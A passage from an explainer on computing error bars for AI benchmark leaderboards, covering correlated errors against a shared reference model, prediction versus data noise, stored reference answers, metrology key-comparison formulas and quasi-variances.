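| T₁ with R | √(4 + 16) = 4.5 |
| T₁ with T₂ | √(4 + 4) = 2.8 |
| T₁ with T₂, treating the two differences from R as independent | √(20 + 20) = 6.3 |

Readers can easily make the mistake in the last row if a leaderboard publishes only differences from R and their error bars. The two differences share R's error, so their covariance is 16, and leaving it out more than doubles the standard error.

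Part of the shared error remains in normalised scores. The difference between two skill scores is (T₁ − T₂) / (perfect score − R), where T₁ and T₂ are the models' raw scores and R is the reference's. If a perfect score is 60, raw scores of 50 and 55 are 25 percentage points apart after normalisation when the reference scores 40, and 33 points apart when it scores 45. An error in the reference therefore widens or narrows every gap but leaves the models in the same order.

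### Noise from answers and noise from questions

The errors may also be correlated because the models answer the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of error:

total variance = prediction variance + data variance.

A model's score is noisy because the model can give different answers to the same question (prediction noise) and because the evaluator could have chosen other questions (data noise). Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting each of 50 questions right and a 10% chance on each of another 50. Its expected score is 50%, with a standard error of 3 points from prediction noise and 4 from data noise. The total standard error is √(3² + 4²), or 5 points.

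If a second model answers the same questions and has the same chance of getting each one right, the data noise cancels in the comparison. The difference between the two scores then has a standard error of √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points, compared with 7.1 if each model had answered a separate set of questions. Averaging nine answers per question from both models would reduce the standard error to 1.4 points. Averaging can't remove data noise, which matters when models find different questions hard.

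Wang compared pairs of models on many tests whose answers are either right or wrong. A paired analysis compares the results question by question. The approximate figures below are for models near 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaging many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
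| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaging many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons. It was about twice as large on MATH500, a mathematics test, and about six times as large in one comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a software test. The ratio depends on how much randomness the evaluator allows in the answers. On CRUXEval, another coding test, data noise was larger at a low-randomness setting, although total noise was about the same.

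The total noise was predictable enough to estimate with a rule of thumb. With one answer per question, the standard error of the paired difference between two models is close to that of a single model's score, √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is accuracy and N is the number of questions. For two models with about 70% accuracy on 500 questions, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so a gap of 4 points is barely significant.

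Wang objects to leaderboards that calculate each model's error bar from its comparison with one fixed reference. Two similar models can both differ greatly from the reference on individual questions but little from each other, which would make these error bars far too wide for comparing the two. Wang found few such discrepancies in the total noise, but studied only tests with right and wrong answers, and win rates from a judge may behave differently.

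### Reference answers sampled once

Reusing one stored reference answer per prompt, as AlpacaEval does, keeps the reference's prediction noise the same in every evaluation. If the stored answers happen to be a little worse than the reference's usual answers, every test model gets a slightly higher win rate. Rerunning the test model or the judge will not reveal this error.

Suppose T's chance of winning on a prompt has a standard deviation of 30 points across the answers the reference could produce. Over 805 prompts, using one stored answer for each adds a standard error of 30/√805, or 1.1 points, to T's win rate. Storing four answers per prompt and comparing T with all of them would halve that to 0.5 points.

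The error matters most when judging whether T is better than the reference. A win rate of 51% against one set of stored answers might have been 49% against another. The error matters less when comparing two test models, since both are scored against the same stored answers. But it doesn't cancel exactly, because an unusually bad stored answer can let both models win a prompt that only one of them would otherwise have won.

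Evaluators can test stored answers the way Hamill and Juras test a skill score. They can generate a new set of answers from the reference model, with the same settings, and enter it as a test model. The answers need to be new because the stored ones would always score exactly 50% against themselves. The new set's expected win rate is also 50%, but with 805 prompts and no ties, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so a result of 53% would be unremarkable. A result of 56% would suggest that the stored answers were unusually weak or came from another version of the model.

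### When the test model helped to set the reference

Sometimes the reference is an average that includes the test model. National measurement laboratories have a standard way of handling this in key comparisons, where they all measure the same object, combine their results into a reference value and report how far each result is from it.

Bich, Cox and colleagues (2002), in *Proposed guidelines for the evaluation of key comparison data*, recommend a weighted average for consistent results, with weights proportional to 1/u², where u is a laboratory's standard uncertainty. The uncertainty of a laboratory's difference from that average is given by

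u²(difference) = u²(laboratory) − u²(reference).

The same rule is part of the widely used procedure in Cox (2002), in *The evaluation of key comparison data*.

The sign is minus because the laboratory's error is also in the reference, so the two errors are not independent and their variances don't simply add. If the laboratory's result is too high, it also raises the average, which makes the difference between them smaller than the error. The derivation has three steps.

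1. Laboratory i has a weight of u²(reference)/u²(i) in the average.
2. The covariance between its result and the average is its weight times its own variance, which equals u²(reference).
3. The variance of the difference is therefore u²(i) + u²(reference) − 2u²(reference), or u²(i) − u²(reference).

Suppose four evaluators independently run T on the same benchmark, each with a standard error of 2 points. Their average has a standard error of 1. The difference between one of the four and the average has a standard error of √(4 − 1), or 1.7. For a fifth evaluator who wasn't included in the average, it is √(4 + 1), or 2.2. A 4-point difference is therefore 2.3 standard errors for one of the four but only 1.8 for the fifth, so adding the variances in both cases could hide a discrepancy. The same subtraction applies to a model's distance from the weighted average of a pool that includes it, provided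 that the errors are independent.

In the extreme case, one participant sets the reference. That participant's difference from the reference is then always zero, with no uncertainty, however noisy its measurement was. An anchor model on a leaderboard has no error bar for the same reason.

Weighted averages can come close to this extreme. If three laboratories have an uncertainty of 4 and a fourth has an uncertainty of 1, the fourth gets 84% of the weight. At a meeting of CCAUV, the international committee for measurements of sound and vibration, a representative of the US standards institute NIST objected strongly to the weighted average. The *Guide to the Analysis of CCT Key Comparison Results* (CCT Working Group for Key Comparisons, 2026), written for temperature and humidity measurements, now recommends limiting the influence of results with unusually small uncertainties and checking whether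 the results are more scattered than their stated uncertainties imply. If they are, the simple formula above gives error bars that are too small.

The guide defines the reference value as the best estimate of the true value that the measurements allow. Participants in most earlier temperature comparisons had made weaker claims about it. In one comparison, they described it as a common baseline with no further physical meaning, and in another they decided not to calculate one. Averaging the participants' results cannot reveal an error that they all share.

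Two laboratories can be compared directly without a reference value, and the result can lead to a different conclusion than comparing each with the reference. Suppose a reference value is known almost exactly, and two laboratories with equal uncertainties are 1.8 standard errors above and below it. Neither differs significantly from the reference, but they differ significantly from each other, because the difference between them is 2.5 times its own standard error. Similarly, two AI models that both roughly tie with a reference may not tie with each other.

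### Error bars without a privileged reference

A leaderboard can't print an error bar for every pair of models. With 50 models, there are 1,225 pairs. Quasi-variances summarise them with one number per model. Firth (2000), in *QV Calculator*, chooses numbers q₁, q₂ and so on such that, for every pair,

Var(estimate i − estimate j) ≈ qᵢ + qⱼ.

A reader can then treat the estimates as if they were independent. The calculation starts from the full covariance matrix of the estimates and minimises the sum, over all pairs, of

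[log(actual variance) − log(qᵢ + qⱼ)]².

Using logarithms controls the percentage error, so the method gives small variances as much weight as large ones when approximating them. Moving the arbitrary zero of the scale does not change the result.

With three models, the fit is exact, because there are three pairs and three numbers to choose. For the reference,

q_R = [Var(T₁ − R) + Var(T₂ − R) − Var(T₁ − T₂)] / 2.

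In the earlier example, the three variances are 20, 20 and 8, so q_R is 16. The same calculation gives 4 for each test model. The square roots, 4, 2 and 2, are the original standard errors. The reference has its own error bar again, and the test models' error bars no longer include the reference's error.

Firth demonstrates the method on damage rates for five types of cargo ship, with type 1 as the reference.

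| Ship type | Estimate | Usual standard error | Quasi-standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | 0.201 |
| 2 | −0.543 | 0.231 | 0.113 |
| 3 | −0.687 | 0.427 | 0.374 |
| 4 | −0.076 | 0.378 | 0.324 |
| 5 | 0.326 | 0.307 | 0.232 |

Ship types 2 and 5 differ by 0.869. Combining their usual standard errors as if the two estimates were independent gives a standard error of 0.384 for the difference, which is then 2.3 standard errors. Combining their quasi-standard errors gives 0.258, which matches the value from the full covariance matrix and makes the difference 3.4 standard errors. For all ten pairs of ship types, the quasi-standard errors gave a result within 1% of the correct standard error. For the age of the ships, the largest error for any pair was 6.5%.

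The approximation can fail when models form families of nearly identical versions. Suppose A₁ and A₂ are one family, B₁ and B₂ are another, and in a paired analysis the difference between two models has a variance of 1 within a family and 20 across families. The four quasi-variances would have to add up to 2 to match the within-family comparisons, but to 40 to match the comparisons of A₁ with B₁ and A₂ with B₂, so no four numbers can match both. A leaderboard with many versions of the same few models should therefore publish the largest approximation error beside its quasi-variances, or make the full covariance matrix available for download.
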